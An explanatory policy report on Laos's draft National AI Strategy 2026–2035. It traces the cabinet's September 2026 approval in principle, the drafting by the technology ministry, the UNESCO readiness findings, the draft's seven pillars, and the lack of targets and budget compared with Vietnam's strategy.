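# Laos's Draft National AI Strategy 2026–2035

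## What does a reader need to know about Laos and its digital policy?

The draft National AI Strategy 2026–2035 is the Lao government's plan for developing and using artificial intelligence. The cabinet approved it in principle in September 2026 and sent it back to the Ministry of Technology and Communications (MTC) for revision. The text was not public as of October. Lao officials often discuss the strategy alongside LaoAI, a Lao-language AI tool that the state presents as a national system, and a group of proposed data centres that would run on renewable power. Laos is a landlocked country between China, Vietnam, Cambodia, Thailand and Myanmar, and electricity from its hydropower dams is its leading export.

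### Party, Assembly and cabinet

The Lao People's Revolutionary Party has ruled Laos since the communist Pathet Lao took power in December 1975. In the English text of the constitution, Constitute Project's *Lao People's Democratic Republic 1991 (rev. 2025)* (2025), Article 3 defines the party as the "leading core" of the political system. The party's congress, last held in January 2026, sets the country's direction for the next five years. State bodies then turn that direction into plans, laws and budgets.

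The National Assembly is formally the highest state body. Voters elect it for five years, and it holds two regular sessions a year to adopt laws, approve the budget and choose the prime minister. It has practically no opposition. The lawyer Onepaseuth (2025), in *Researching the Legal System of the Lao People’s Democratic Republic*, counted 163 members in May 2025 and put the party's share above 95%.

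The cabinet, called "the Government" in the constitution, consists of the prime minister, deputy prime ministers, ministers and heads of bodies with ministry rank. It must meet at least once a month with two-thirds of its members present, and a meeting can cover very different subjects. At the two-day meeting in October 2025, ministers considered six draft decrees, including ones on rubber development and banknotes, according to Vientiane Times' *Govt mulls draft decrees, sets development priorities*.

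Laos changed prime ministers less than two weeks after the September decision on AI. Sonexay Siphandone, who had led the government while MTC was writing the draft, became president of the Assembly. On 5 October, all 158 Assembly members present voted to make Saleumxay Kommasith, a career diplomat and former foreign minister, the new prime minister. *Laos names veteran diplomat with international outlook to be new prime minister* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, lists what he promised to deal with first: food production, infrastructure recovery, minerals, major investment projects, tourism, revenue collection and monetary stability. AI is not on the list, although a large data centre could count as a major investment project. One speech is weak evidence of a change in priorities, and the minister responsible for the draft stayed on. Santisouk Simmalavong was still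 head of MTC when he accompanied Saleumxay to Vietnam on 27 November, according to the delegation list in Quân đội nhân dân's *Thủ tướng Lào bắt đầu thăm chính thức Việt Nam* (2026).

MTC is the lead agency for the internet, telecommunications, cybersecurity, innovation and postal services. It both regulates the telecoms sector and promotes investment in digital business, as Sengpunya describes in *Digital Economy in Lao People's Democratic Republic*. The ministry survived a March 2025 reorganisation that cut the number of ministries from 17 to 13 (The Laotian Times, *Laos Approves Government Restructuring, Key Constitutional Amendments*, 2025). It now drafts the AI strategy, oversees LaoAI and signs agreements with prospective data-centre investors, so the people writing the policy work in the same ministry as those promoting the projects.

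### A small economy that has just left the UN's poorest group

The 2025 census put the number of residents in Laos at 7.24 million. The Star's *Laos sees decline in population growth* (May 2026) reported an earlier figure of 6.74 million from the same census, so per-person figures from different months may use different population totals.

On 24 November 2026 Laos left the United Nations list of least developed countries, where it had been since 1971. Countries on the list get trade preferences and some kinds of aid that others do not. The UN judges whether a country is ready to leave by its national income, its health and education, and its vulnerability to economic and environmental shocks. Laos met the threshold on all three. The Straits Times' *Laos ends 55 years on UN list of least developed countries* gives the scores from the UN's 2024 review:

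- Income averaged US$2,503 per person in 2020–2022, against a minimum of US$1,306.
- The health and education index stood at 74.8, against a minimum of 66.
- The vulnerability index stood at 29.8, under a ceiling of 32 (lower is better).

The World Bank still classifies Laos as a lower-middle-income country. A Thai-language article in The Thaiger (2026) comparing Laos with Thailand puts Lao income per person at US$2,150 in 2025, below the average in the UN review. The fall of the kip, the Lao currency, against the dollar probably explains part of the difference.

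The change affects an AI strategy mainly through funding. Some grants and technical assistance for least developed countries will end in stages, and some foreign governments may lend on worse terms, when the state already has a heavy public debt. According to The Straits Times, the Lao government expects most help from the World Bank and UN agencies to continue.

### How far the networks reach

MTC's most recent coverage figures come from Santisouk's speech to a national media congress in July 2026, reported in the Vientiane Times article *Technology ministry ramps up AI infrastructure*. 4G, which can handle video and most apps, reached 78% of villages, while the faster 5G covered 18% of urban areas. Internet users made up 64% of the population.

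These percentages have different denominators. The 4G figure is a share of villages, so small and large villages count equally, whether or not anyone in them can afford a smartphone. The 5G figure is a share of urban areas only, so 5G's reach across the whole country is well below 18%. Only the internet figure is a share of people, and it comes without a definition of how often someone must go online to count as a user.

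It is also unclear which population the 64% refers to. On the census count it comes to about 4.6 million people. But Internet in Laos' *Building Digital Trust* (2026), from a website that follows the country's digital sector, equates 63.6% with more than 5 million users, and that works only if the population is close to 7.9 million. If 5 million is the sounder number, the rate on the census base is nearer 69%. Either way, about a third of residents are offline. (MTC also reports more than 7.8 million mobile subscribers. That is more than the number of residents, so it must be a count of accounts.)

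Coverage is growing slowly. *Lao PDR Marks National Digital Day, Accelerates Digital Transformation* (2026), from the state news agency KPL, reports MTC figures from January 2026 that put 4G coverage at 76% of villages and internet use at 63% of the population. Quality and price have also been weak points. Sengpunya cites a World Bank ranking from August 2022 that placed Laos ninth of the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) for digital access, quality and affordability. The ranking is old, and 5G service has started since.

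Language is also a barrier. Sengpunya notes that Laos recognises 49 ethnic groups and that many children in remote areas do not speak Lao, the language used in schools. Even a very good Lao-language AI tool would leave some citizens working in a second language.

### What a national AI strategy is, and some terms

A national AI strategy sets out what a government wants from AI, which uses come first and which ministries should do the work. It directs the government's own efforts but does not by itself impose duties on companies or citizens or release any money.

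Making a law takes more steps. According to Onepaseuth, whoever proposes one must first get permission from the Assembly's Standing Committee, which acts for the Assembly between sessions. After drafting, the Ministry of Justice checks the text for consistency and the cabinet reviews it. The Assembly then votes, and the president promulgates the law. The resulting law creates obligations. For instance, the cybersecurity law that Laos published in 2026 requires organisations within its scope to send MTC a compliance report every January, according to Internet in Laos. Funding is a separate decision, in which the cabinet proposes a budget and the Assembly approves it. A programme with neither a budget line nor an outside funder is not carried out.

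It is unclear whether the AI strategy needs a vote in the Assembly. Under Article 54 of the constitution, the Assembly approves "national visions, strategic plans, and socio-economic development plans". The Law on Government, as Onepaseuth summarises it, is narrower and covers strategic plans on socio-economic development. A ten-year strategy for a single technology might not fall under either wording.

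In July, Santisouk described LaoAI as a large language model, an AI system that learns to read and write language from large amounts of text. During training, the system repeatedly predicts words and adjusts when it gets them wrong. The amount of text therefore matters a great deal, and Lao has far less digital text than English or Chinese.

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. The industry describes its size by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Internet in Laos' *Laos Is Building an AI Strategy* (2026) describes Lao proposals of very different sizes. The Savan Nexus campus in the southern province of Savannakhet would start at 2 MW, while MTC has described a "Lao Green AI Data Center" of about 1 GW, 500 times as large. Running at full power for a year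 at those sizes, Savan Nexus would use about 17.5 gigawatt-hours of electricity and the MTC centre about 8,760.

### Where the AI strategy sits among the other plans

Laos has three digital economy documents that all start in 2021: a vision to 2040 with broad targets, a strategy to 2030 that serves as the roadmap, and a plan to 2025 with the work for each year. The strategy covers eight areas, including legislation, infrastructure, skills and security, according to the summary of the Ministry of Technology and Communications' *National Digital Economy Development Vision (2021–2040) for Lao People’s Democratic Republic*. The vision already lists AI, along with big data and blockchain, among the technologies the country should prepare for.

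Laos has been slow to carry out its digital policy, which Sengpunya blames on economic uncertainty, high inflation and the weak kip. The digital economy made up 3% of GDP in 2019, and the government wants it to reach 7% by 2030. "Internet in Laos" still listed 3% as the current share in July 2026, so either the share has hardly changed or nobody has published a newer figure.

The digital documents sit under the five-year National Socio-Economic Development Plan for 2026–2030. Sonexay presented the plan to the party congress in January 2026, and the Assembly adopted it at the session that closed on 27 March, according to Vietnam News Agency's *Laos approves railway linking to Vietnam, adopts key development plans*. Vientiane Times' *Govt maps Laos’ development path to 2030* reports that the plan targets growth of at least 6% a year and treats the digital economy as a key driver, and that growth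 averaged 4.24% over the previous five years. The new prime minister has forecast 5.1% for 2026, according to Tiền Phong's *Tân Thủ tướng Lào đặt mục tiêu hạn chế xuất khẩu* (2026). The plan therefore assumes faster growth than Laos has recently achieved, and any digital spending that relies on rising revenue depends on that growth too.

The digital transformation programme is the newest part of Laos's digital policy. In late January 2026, Sonexay told ministers and provincial governors to personally lead the change to digital administration under the headings of digital government, digital economy and digital society. The Star's *Lao govt sets 2026 as decisive year for digital transformation* gives a schedule with a foundation phase in 2026–2027, a strengthening phase in 2028–2029 and a full review in 2030. Sonexay also ordered faster work on LaoAI and a new AI data centre while the AI strategy,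 which would explain the purpose of this work, was still being drafted.

| Document | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Digital economy vision | 2021–2040 | In force |
| Digital economy strategy | 2021–2030 | In force |
| Digital economy plan | 2021–2025 | Period over; Sonexay ordered a review in January 2026 |
| Socio-economic development plan | 2026–2030 | Adopted by the Assembly, March 2026 |
| Digital transformation plan | 2026–2030 | In January 2026 Sonexay told agencies to finish it for the Assembly |
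| Draft AI strategy | 2026–2035 | Approved in principle, September 2026; under revision |

In August 2026, MTC was still working from the older documents. It presented its Lao Digital Week as support for the five-year plan and the digital economy strategy, according to The Star's *Lao Digital Week to drive digital transformation* (2026). Both end in 2030, as does the digital transformation programme, while the AI strategy would run until 2035. Of the other digital documents, only the 2040 vision covers 2031–2035, and funding for those years would depend on a five-year plan that nobody has written yet.

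## What did the cabinet decide in September 2026, and what force does it have?

The cabinet discussed the draft AI strategy at its monthly meeting on 22 and 23 September 2026, chaired by Sonexay Siphandone, then prime minister. Ministers approved it in principle, along with a satellite strategy for the same ten years, and told MTC to revise both drafts in line with their comments. The decision politically commits the government to an AI strategy of roughly this kind, but it does not finalize the text or legally bind companies or citizens.

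### The meeting and its instructions

AI was one of many items on the cabinet's two-day agenda. According to Xinhua's *Lao gov't discusses key socio-economic priorities* (2026), ministers were also dealing with flood and landslide damage, African swine fever in six provinces and average inflation of 7.7%. The state had collected 78% of the year's revenue target and carried out 56% of its planned spending. Besides the two technology strategies, the cabinet approved action plans on gender equality, on mothers and children, and on violence against women and children. It also endorsed revised drafts of the electricity and minerals laws and a proposal to merge the laws on health insurance and social security. With so much to cover, ministers probably did not examine the ten-year AI strategy line by line.

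The most detailed account of the AI item comes from the Russian government's newspaper. Oleg Kiryanov, citing Vientiane Times, wrote it up in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Лаос принял программу ускоренного развития спутниковых технологий и ИИ* (2026). The reported instructions and aims were to:

- develop the infrastructure and databases that AI needs
- train Lao specialists
- identify the sectors where AI could benefit Laos most
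- work out conditions for attracting investment and international technology cooperation
- keep to "neutrality in technological cooperation", a phrase reported without a definition.

The first two are broad aims that almost any national AI strategy would contain. The instructions on sectors and investment conditions are more informative because they show what the drafters still have to do. MTC had already discussed priority sectors publicly at a regional roundtable in October 2025, according to the timeline in Internet in Laos, but eleven months later the cabinet was still asking for the sectors to be identified. Perhaps ministers found the list too long or wanted reasons for it. Either way, the October 2025 list is not a reliable guide to which sectors the final strategy will prioritize.

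None of the reported instructions comes with a budget, a deadline or a division of work between ministries. At the same meeting, Sonexay told ministries and local authorities to turn government decisions into action plans with clear responsibilities, deadlines and measurable results, a standard the AI strategy was still far from meeting.

The government had started looking for investors before the request for investment conditions. Its investment plan for 2026–2030 lists data centres, AI, information technology and financial technology as promising fields. Kiryanov explains that the government hopes such projects will create skilled jobs and make the country less dependent on investment in natural resources. On 25 September, two days after the cabinet meeting, senior MTC and provincial officials chaired the signing of a memorandum of understanding (MoU, a statement of intent) for the Savan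 Nexus campus. The parties must have prepared it before the cabinet met, so the approval is unlikely to have prompted it. They were evidently willing to sign without knowing what the final strategy would require of them.

### The satellite strategy

The companion document, the Satellite Development and Utilization Strategy 2026–2035, covers satellite infrastructure and the use of data collected from space, but not rockets or a launch site. Kiryanov lists the intended uses as farming, weather and flood forecasting, environmental monitoring, transport, communications and government planning.

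The two strategies overlap. A satellite image of a flood is of limited use to a district official until someone or some software turns it into a map of which villages are under water. AI can do much of that work, given good local data and people who can check the results. Both plans therefore compete for the same small group of specialists, whose shortage the Lao authorities acknowledge. Neither Kiryanov nor Xinhua mentions a joint programme or a shared budget.

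The cabinet also asked for the satellite draft to name specific areas of investment and international cooperation. It made this request of both drafts, which suggests that ministers found them vague about who would pay and which foreign partners would be involved.

### How "approved in principle" became "adopted"

News reports differed on how far the AI strategy had progressed. Kiryanov reports in his second paragraph that the cabinet approved the documents in principle and told MTC to revise them, but his article's headline uses the Russian verb for "adopted", which wrongly suggests that the process was over.

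Xinhua's report, which relied on the Lao state news agency KPL, is ambiguous in a different way. It says the government "approved in principle several strategic plans and draft laws", and gives the action plans on women and children as examples. The next sentence, which covers the AI and satellite strategies, begins "It also approved" and omits "in principle". The writer probably just didn't repeat the phrase, but on a strict reading the AI strategy was further along than the action plans. Xinhua still calls the AI document a draft, though it leaves out the order to revise it.

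Internet in Laos, citing Vientiane Times and KPL, also reports that the cabinet approved the strategy in principle and directed revisions. This agrees with Kiryanov's text, and Xinhua's report does not contradict it. However, these accounts are all second-hand, and none reproduces the Lao wording of the decision. The strategy's broad status is well supported, but the exact terms of the order to MTC are less certain.

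Lao and Vietnamese outlets also drop "in principle" from headlines. In February, Vientiane Times ran the headline *Govt approves 10-year development strategy, legal reforms*, but reported in its first sentence that the government had only "agreed in principle to adopt" the strategy. A month later, Vietnam News Agency ran a headline about Laos approving a railway to Vietnam, when the National Assembly had approved the project in principle. A headline with "approves" is therefore poor evidence that a Lao plan is final.

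### What the approval settles

Approval in principle is a routine stage in the cabinet's work. At the February meeting, ministers approved four documents in principle: the ten-year socio-economic strategy, a policy on electric vehicles, and two draft decrees, one on hazardous goods and one on non-governmental organisations. They told the responsible sectors to refine them. Another five documents went out for written comments only, which looks like an earlier or lesser form of review. In June, the cabinet also approved in principle a rural development agenda and a decree on sub-district administration, according to Vientiane Times' *Govt sets path for rural development, governance reform* (2026).

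In September, the cabinet supported the general direction of the AI strategy, though it could have rejected the idea or sent it out for comment without endorsing it. MTC can now cite that support to other ministries, donors and investors. This matters because MTC needs cooperation from bodies it does not control, such as the finance ministry or the state electricity utility.

Even after the approval, MTC may change the draft's wording, order of priorities and targets. Nobody has published a budget or said which body would check progress. A ministry would not break any law by ignoring the draft. The cabinet could also drop the strategy, although doing so after publicly endorsing it would be embarrassing.

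It is also unclear what form final adoption will take. Internet in Laos suggests that formal adoption typically requires an identifiable decision, a decree or a published text. The phrase "approved in principle" gives little indication of the form, because the cabinet uses it for documents that are finalized in very different ways. A draft decree becomes binding once the government issues it, while a strategy may end up as an annex to a decision, a printed booklet or a launch event. If the constitution's clause on "strategic plans" covers the AI strategy, the Assembly would also need to approve it.

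### The ten-year economic strategy as a precedent

The closest available comparison to the draft AI strategy is the socio-economic strategy that the cabinet approved in principle on 24–25 February 2026. It covers the same decade, went through the same kind of cabinet meeting under the same prime minister, and also went back for refinement.

The Assembly closed its session on 27 March, about a month after the cabinet meeting. In his closing speech, the Assembly's president, Xaysomphone Phomvihane, treated the ten-year strategy as settled policy, calling on the new government to give priority to implementing it along with the vision to 2055 and the five-year plan. But of these three documents, Vietnam News Agency's list of what lawmakers adopted at that session includes only the five-year plan. The Assembly may have approved the strategy without the agency reporting it, or the cabinet may have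 finalised it on its own. Or perhaps nobody saw a need for a separate final act once the leadership had agreed on the content.

On this precedent, a Lao strategy can start to guide policy within weeks of approval in principle, and the public may never see clearly when it was adopted. The AI strategy could therefore already be guiding policy by the time of any formal announcement, which is a reason to take it seriously before then.

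But the cabinet discussed the economic strategy only after the ruling party's congress had approved a ten-year development strategy for 2026–2035 in January. The party leader, Thongloun Sisoulith, described that decision to an audience in Hanoi, according to *Top Lao leader briefs on outcomes of LPRP's 12th National Congress*, published by Vietnam's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By February the cabinet was therefore working out the details of a party decision. There is no report of the congress endorsing a separate AI strategy, so that strategy depends more on the cabinet's approval, and MTC has more room to revise the draft or let it stall.

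| Step | Socio-economic strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Party congress | Approved a ten-year strategy, January 2026 | No separate approval reported |
| Cabinet approval in principle | 24–25 February 2026 | 22–23 September 2026 |
| Order to revise | Yes | Yes |
| Next public sign of progress | Assembly president urged implementation, 27 March | None reported by early December |

### A new prime minister, the same technology minister

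Sonexay moved from the cabinet to the Assembly on 5 October for a reason unrelated to AI. The Assembly's president, Xaysomphone, had died on 8 August, months after the Assembly re-elected him, and the party needed a successor. Thai PBS World's *Laos makes major leadership reshuffle, names Saleumxay new PM* links the reshuffle to his death.

The new prime minister, Saleumxay Kommasith, was the standing deputy prime minister until his election, according to *Quốc hội Lào kiện toàn các chức vụ lãnh đạo chủ chốt* in the Vietnamese party newspaper Nhân Dân. He therefore belonged to the cabinet that approved the draft in September. Sonexay now leads the body that would vote on the strategy if it needs a vote. For MTC, this was about the least disruptive way Laos could have changed prime ministers.

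The priorities that Saleumxay gave the Assembly on his first day did not include AI, but they covered only the last three months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Lao gov't sets key 2026 priorities to drive growth* (2026). The government was also repairing roads after floods, which was more urgent than a plan that runs to 2035. Still, the list suggests that finishing the strategy before the end of the year was not one of his main goals.

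The Assembly held its autumn session from 5 to 21 October. The published agenda included reports on the economic plan and the budget, audit results and eight draft laws, but Nhân Dân does not name the AI strategy among the items. If the strategy needs the Assembly's approval, the next ordinary session that could approve it will probably be in 2027.

### The search for a final text

MTC had a good opportunity to present a finished strategy on 21 October, when it opened Lao Digital Week 2026 in Vientiane. That day's forum on digital transformation and AI drew more than 200 people from government, embassies, international organisations and business. Technology minister Santisouk Simmalavong spoke, and deputy prime minister Khamlieng Outhakaysone called for wider use of digital technology in public administration. Xinhua's *Laos holds high-level forum to advance digital transformation* (2026)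 contains no announcement about the AI strategy. MTC may still have been revising the strategy a month after the cabinet meeting.

The weekly news digests from Internet in Laos do not mention the strategy's adoption either. *Laos Tech Digest #2641* (2026), which covers the week Saleumxay took office, led with a visit by Vietnam's prime minister and the handover of a Vietnamese system for population records and identity cards. *Laos Tech Digest #2643* (2026), for the week of the forum, describes Digital Week as a policy and showcase event and mentions the AI strategy only as background. *Laos Tech Digest #2644* (2026), for the following week, is mostly about companies and includes a Thai operator's investment in Lao Telecom. *Laos Tech Digest #2645* (2026), which runs to 8 November, describes the week as quiet and reports progress on digital signatures.

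By early December 2026, no final text, decree or second cabinet discussion of the strategy had come to light. This is reasonable evidence that the government had not launched it publicly, but weaker evidence that nothing had happened. The digests follow published news, much of it from foreign outlets, and could miss a decision that circulated only in Lao or only inside the government. The cabinet also meets monthly, so it should have had at least two chances since September to look at a revised draft.

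The Lao government publicises strategies when it wants to. In June 2026 it launched a science, technology and innovation strategy for 2026–2040, with 17 programmes and 85 projects, according to Xinhua's *Laos sets national strategy to boost technology, innovation* (2026). A similar launch for AI that gave the number of projects and the ministry responsible for each would be the clearest sign that MTC had finished its revisions.

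## How was the draft prepared, and what does it propose?

MTC worked on the draft for at least eighteen months before the cabinet discussed it. For much of that time, it was also leading a review with UNESCO of how ready Laos was for AI. The fullest public description of the draft comes from a roundtable in Vientiane in October 2025, where participants discussed a version with five ambitions, seven pillars and nine priority sectors. That version is eleven months older than the one ministers approved in principle, and MTC may have changed it considerably in between.

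### The drafting, from March 2025 to July 2026

News reports name one drafter, Bounpasith Phisamay. The Star's *AI set to advance digital governance, industry, ethics in Laos* describes Bounpasith as responsible for drafting the national strategy. In March 2025 Bounpasith spoke at a workshop on the AI workforce, governance and ethics. The talk covered definitions of AI and progress so far, which suggests the work was at an early stage. Ten months later, UNESCO (2026) listed an assistant minister, Phonpasit Phissamay, as MTC's contact for a national workshop on AI. This is probably the same person, since Lao names have no single Latin spelling, although the given names differ more than usual.

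The ministry's research body, the Applied Research Institute for Smart Technology (ARIST), may have contributed too. It helped organise the October roundtable and, in December 2025, a two-day workshop on producing good Lao-language data for AI, according to KPL's *Australia Backs Laos in Advancing High-Quality Lao Language Data for AI Development* (2025). No report describes the institute as having a formal role in the drafting.

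Most of the meetings on record dealt with AI in general or with the UNESCO review. MTC held a workshop on responsible AI for government agencies in June 2025, according to the timeline in Internet in Laos. In July, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) held a dialogue on AI with officials, businesses, civil society and young people. Vientiane Times (2025) reports that the dialogue showcased the ministry's work on the review.

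The October roundtable was closer to a consultation on the strategy itself. AI Singapore, a research programme, organised it with MTC and ARIST. Officials, educators and people from private companies attended, according to Orlowski's report on the meeting, *AI Governance in the Lao PDR*. Vice minister Saysana Sitthiphone opened the session by stressing that Laos urgently needed to prepare for AI.

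MTC does not appear to have published the draft for comment. It consulted mostly people it had invited, who gave their views on AI policy without necessarily seeing the wording. This matters because trust was already a problem. In *Remarks at Capacity Building Programme on AI Governance*, Bakhodir Burkhanov, the UN's resident coordinator in Laos, told officials that people consulted had raised worries about misinformation, bias and a lack of transparency, and that public trust in digital services was fragile. He also complained that ministries, universities and businesses often wrote separate digital or AI strategies with little coordination.

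MTC gave few updates on the draft's progress. On 10 January 2026 Santisouk said that Laos was drafting an AI strategy, according to The Laotian Times' *Laos Sets Digital Transformation as Key Driver of Modernization*. On 14 July he told the national media congress that the draft would soon go to the government, and it reached the cabinet ten weeks later.

### The UNESCO readiness assessment

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. It sets standards but does not bind governments as a treaty would. UNESCO uses its readiness assessment methodology (RAM) to measure how well prepared a country is to carry out the recommendation. The assessment produces findings and recommendations rather than a pass or fail.

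For the assessment, UNESCO uses a long questionnaire with questions such as which ministries are responsible for AI, whether the government has chosen priority sectors, and whether it tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service. Work in Laos began in January 2025 and involved consultations throughout the year with government agencies, companies, academics, civil society and international partners, according to Vientiane Times' *Laos reveals AI ethics readiness strategies*.

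Internet in Laos calls the assessment's result an independent baseline for the strategy. This overstates its independence, because Santisouk described MTC as the assessment's host and lead implementer. The ministry therefore helped run a review of its own field while writing the strategy the review was supposed to inform. The findings are still fairly blunt, so there is little reason to think MTC softened them much.

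UNESCO's *LAO P.D.R. Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) runs to 72 pages and covers five areas.

UNESCO found that Laos had no rules on the main legal questions about AI, such as transparency, accountability and how people can challenge a decision made by an algorithm. The country's general laws on data and cybercrime had no provisions specific to AI.

On social and cultural issues, UNESCO found that poor infrastructure, high prices and low digital literacy limit access to AI in rural areas. It also found too few native Lao researchers working on Lao datasets and language tools. The risk is that people who don't speak Lao will end up deciding what counts as normal Lao, and that local dialects and customs will disappear from the data.

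University computer science and software engineering departments are small and rarely work with other disciplines. UNESCO welcomed new school courses on AI and computing but wanted the government to check whether the courses are effective.

The economic findings help explain why few companies use AI. Much of the economy is informal, investment in information technology is low, and most foreign investment goes into extracting natural resources. Some firms in telecoms, banking, logistics and manufacturing have started using AI tools, mostly in a market that foreign platforms dominate. UNESCO also found that budget shortfalls were making existing e-government projects hard to sustain. A new AI programme would face the same difficulty.

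On technical infrastructure, UNESCO called for firm funding for networks, data centres and cybersecurity. It also called for affordable computing for the people who build AI systems. A data centre in Savannakhet would do little for a Lao university lab if foreign customers used all its capacity.

To illustrate these gaps, Burkhanov said in the speech that about 5% of primary schools had internet access and 1% of the workforce had jobs in information and communications technology. Burkhanov also cited research spending below 1% of GDP, but this is weaker evidence of a gap, since many richer countries also spend less than 1%.

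Burkhanov summarised the assessment's recommendations, which begin on page 57, as calls for better coordination, investment in people, and governance that involves several sectors. The most specific was to create a national AI council or give its work to an existing coordinating body. A short chapter after the recommendations divides them into phases, but neither the executive summary nor the news reports of the launch give dates for those phases.

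About 250 people attended the launch in Vientiane on 27 January 2026, according to US-ASEAN Business Council's *Laos Advances AI Governance and National Health AI Initiatives* (2026). The Laotian Times' *Laos Develops National AI Strategy Guided by UNESCO Ethics Framework* (2026) reports that the government announced there that the assessment would guide its AI strategy. A draft with seven pillars had existed for at least three months by then. The findings could have shaped that draft, because Bounpasith spoke at a workshop for the assessment in March 2025. People outside the government can't check how much the assessment influenced the draft until MTC publishes the text.

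### Laos in the readiness indexes

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranks governments by how prepared they are to use AI. Its 2025 index placed Laos 125th, with a score of 29.18. Orlowski says the index covers 172 countries, while the US-ASEAN Business Council says 195. The larger number is probably right, because the index aims to cover nearly every government in the world.

Network Readiness Index's *Lao People's Democratic Republic* (2025) gives a similar picture of the country's use of information and communications technology in general, ranking it 106th of 127 economies. This broader index does not measure AI and compares Laos with a different set of countries, so the lower relative position does not mean that Laos is better at AI than at ordinary digital technology. Neither rank helps much in deciding which problem to fix first, and the UNESCO findings are more useful for that.

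### What the October 2025 outline contains

Orlowski describes the draft as a roadmap that the government would keep adapting. Its vision is for AI to drive digital transformation and, through that, sustainable development. Its five ambitions are to prepare priority sectors for AI; reduce ethical, social and security risks; develop economic opportunities; preserve Lao language and culture within AI systems; and strengthen Laos's role in regional and international AI governance.

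The seven pillars contain the actual work. The table sets them beside the UNESCO findings they come closest to answering.

| Pillar | What it would create or support | Related UNESCO finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation and governance | AI-specific legal rules, coordination between agencies, data-protection rules, ethical oversight | No law on transparency, accountability or redress |
| Human resources | AI literacy, reformed science and technology teaching, retraining, foreign experts | Low digital literacy and a weak supply of skilled people |
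| Digital and data infrastructure | Faster networks, national data centres, AI operations centres, accessible public data | Weak networks and too little affordable computing |
| Research and development | A National AI Research Centre, university labs, ways to fund research | Small departments that seldom work together |
| AI entrepreneurship | Funding and incubation for Lao firms, access to markets, preference for Lao products | Few start-ups, and a market that foreign platforms dominate |
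| Adoption by sector | AI in nine sectors | Companies only beginning to use AI |
| International cooperation | Partnerships for expertise, investment and good practice, especially within ASEAN | Need for continued investment in local capacity |

The outline does not fully explain several of these items. The National AI Research Centre would presumably bring together scattered researchers and work on problems that foreign companies have little reason to solve, such as speech recognition for Lao dialects. But MTC already has ARIST, and Orlowski does not say whether the new centre would replace it, absorb it or compete with it for staff. The "AI operations centres" could be anything from computer rooms to offices that run AI services for ministries.

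The preference for Lao-made products is the proposal most likely to cause arguments. It would address UNESCO's concern about foreign platforms by giving local firms a first customer, probably the state. But if the local products are worse, civil servants and citizens will get poorer services. The preference may also deter some of the foreign technology companies that the government wants to attract.

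The nine sectors are government services, industry, agriculture, health, education, finance, transport, tourism and environmental management. They cover most of what a government does, so it's hard to see them as priorities. In September the cabinet was still asking for a list of priorities. Energy is missing unless "industry" includes it.

Officials have also given two different answers about where to deploy AI first, and neither necessarily reflects the draft. According to the US-ASEAN Business Council, health was the first field in February 2026, when MTC agreed to study a national health AI platform with Chinese partners. In July, Vientiane Times reported that Santisouk had told the media congress the government was starting with finance and banking, particularly budget revenue and tax collection. There are good arguments for starting with tax, since the finance ministry already holds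 digital records and a system that finds unpaid tax could help to pay for itself. Health data is more scattered, and mistakes can injure people.

Santisouk's July speech included other proposals that are not in the October outline: a national platform for analysing information, a centre that would use AI to detect fake news and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), and an early warning system for information security. MTC may have added them to the draft after October, or they may have been separate projects that Santisouk mentioned because the audience was journalists.

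The outline's age is also slightly uncertain. Orlowski's report links to a UNESCO article about the January launch, so Orlowski finished it at least three months after the roundtable and could have used a later version of the draft. Even then, the outline would be about eight months older than the cabinet's version.

### Gaps the outline leaves

Every UNESCO area has at least one matching pillar. This is unsurprising, because most national AI strategies have chapters on law, skills, infrastructure and research, and most developing countries have gaps in all four. Specific problems that UNESCO raised and the outline does not address are more informative. However, Orlowski's account is a summary, so an omission there is only weak evidence of an omission in the draft.

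The clearest case is affordability. The infrastructure pillar would extend fast networks, but the outline has nothing about the price of a phone or a data plan. Orlowski counts mobile coverage of about 96% as one of the country's advantages. The ministry's July figures break coverage down by type of network, with 98% of villages having a 2G signal, which is good for calls and text messages, and 85% having 3G. A public service that needed 4G would miss more than a fifth of villages, even if everyone could afford to use it.

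The outline only partly addresses UNESCO's concern about language. Preserving Lao is one of the five ambitions, but UNESCO's concern was narrower. It focused on who builds the datasets and whether they represent local dialects, norms and values. A government could have an impressive Lao-language system without addressing either issue. The outline also does not mention LaoAI, which the state presented a month after the roundtable.

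The outline promises AI-specific rules and ethical oversight, but it does not mention a right to challenge an automated decision, one of the three missing protections that UNESCO named. This gap will matter quite soon if the government begins with tax collection, because a general commitment to ethics won't give a shopkeeper whom an AI system wrongly flags for unpaid tax anyone to appeal to.

Orlowski praises the drafters for acknowledging the country's weak infrastructure outside the main cities, little available data and shortage of skills. According to Orlowski, they also put preparation and safeguards ahead of rapid deployment. The roundtable compared this kind of governance to a seatbelt, which lets a driver go faster safely, rather than a brake. Orlowski was a guest of the ministry that wrote the draft, but the weaknesses the drafters acknowledged closely match UNESCO's findings.

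The government did not wait for safeguards before introducing its own AI tool. It released the LaoAI app to the public in November 2025 and began using the tool internally in April 2026, while the strategy was still a draft and Laos had no AI-specific law. This approach is defensible because drafting and summarising documents are fairly low-risk uses, and officials learn more from a working tool than from a workshop. But it means that ministries were already departing from the order of work set out in the draft.

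### Targets, money and responsibility

Like the cabinet's instructions, the outline comes without a budget or interim deadlines, and no numerical targets for the draft are public. Vietnam's strategy, which the government in Hanoi approved less than a month before the Lao cabinet met, shows what such details look like. It has nine pillars that cover much of the same ground as the Lao seven. Kim Loan (2026), in *Gov't approves National AI Strategy*, lists these targets for 2030:

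- AI support for all online public services and for the processing of all administrative applications
- at least five shared national AI platforms
- at least eight Vietnamese-language AI models
- at least ten Vietnamese AI brands that can compete abroad
- a place among the top three countries in Southeast Asia for AI research and development.

The heads of Vietnam's ministries and provinces answer to the prime minister for the results. Funding is to come from state orders and tenders, public-private partnerships and international investment funds, though Kim Loan gives no total. Some of the targets are poor measures, since an agency could report 100% by adding a bad chatbot to every online service. Still, journalists in Vietnam can check in 2030 whether the eight language models exist and which minister was responsible, while those in Laos have nothing comparable to check.

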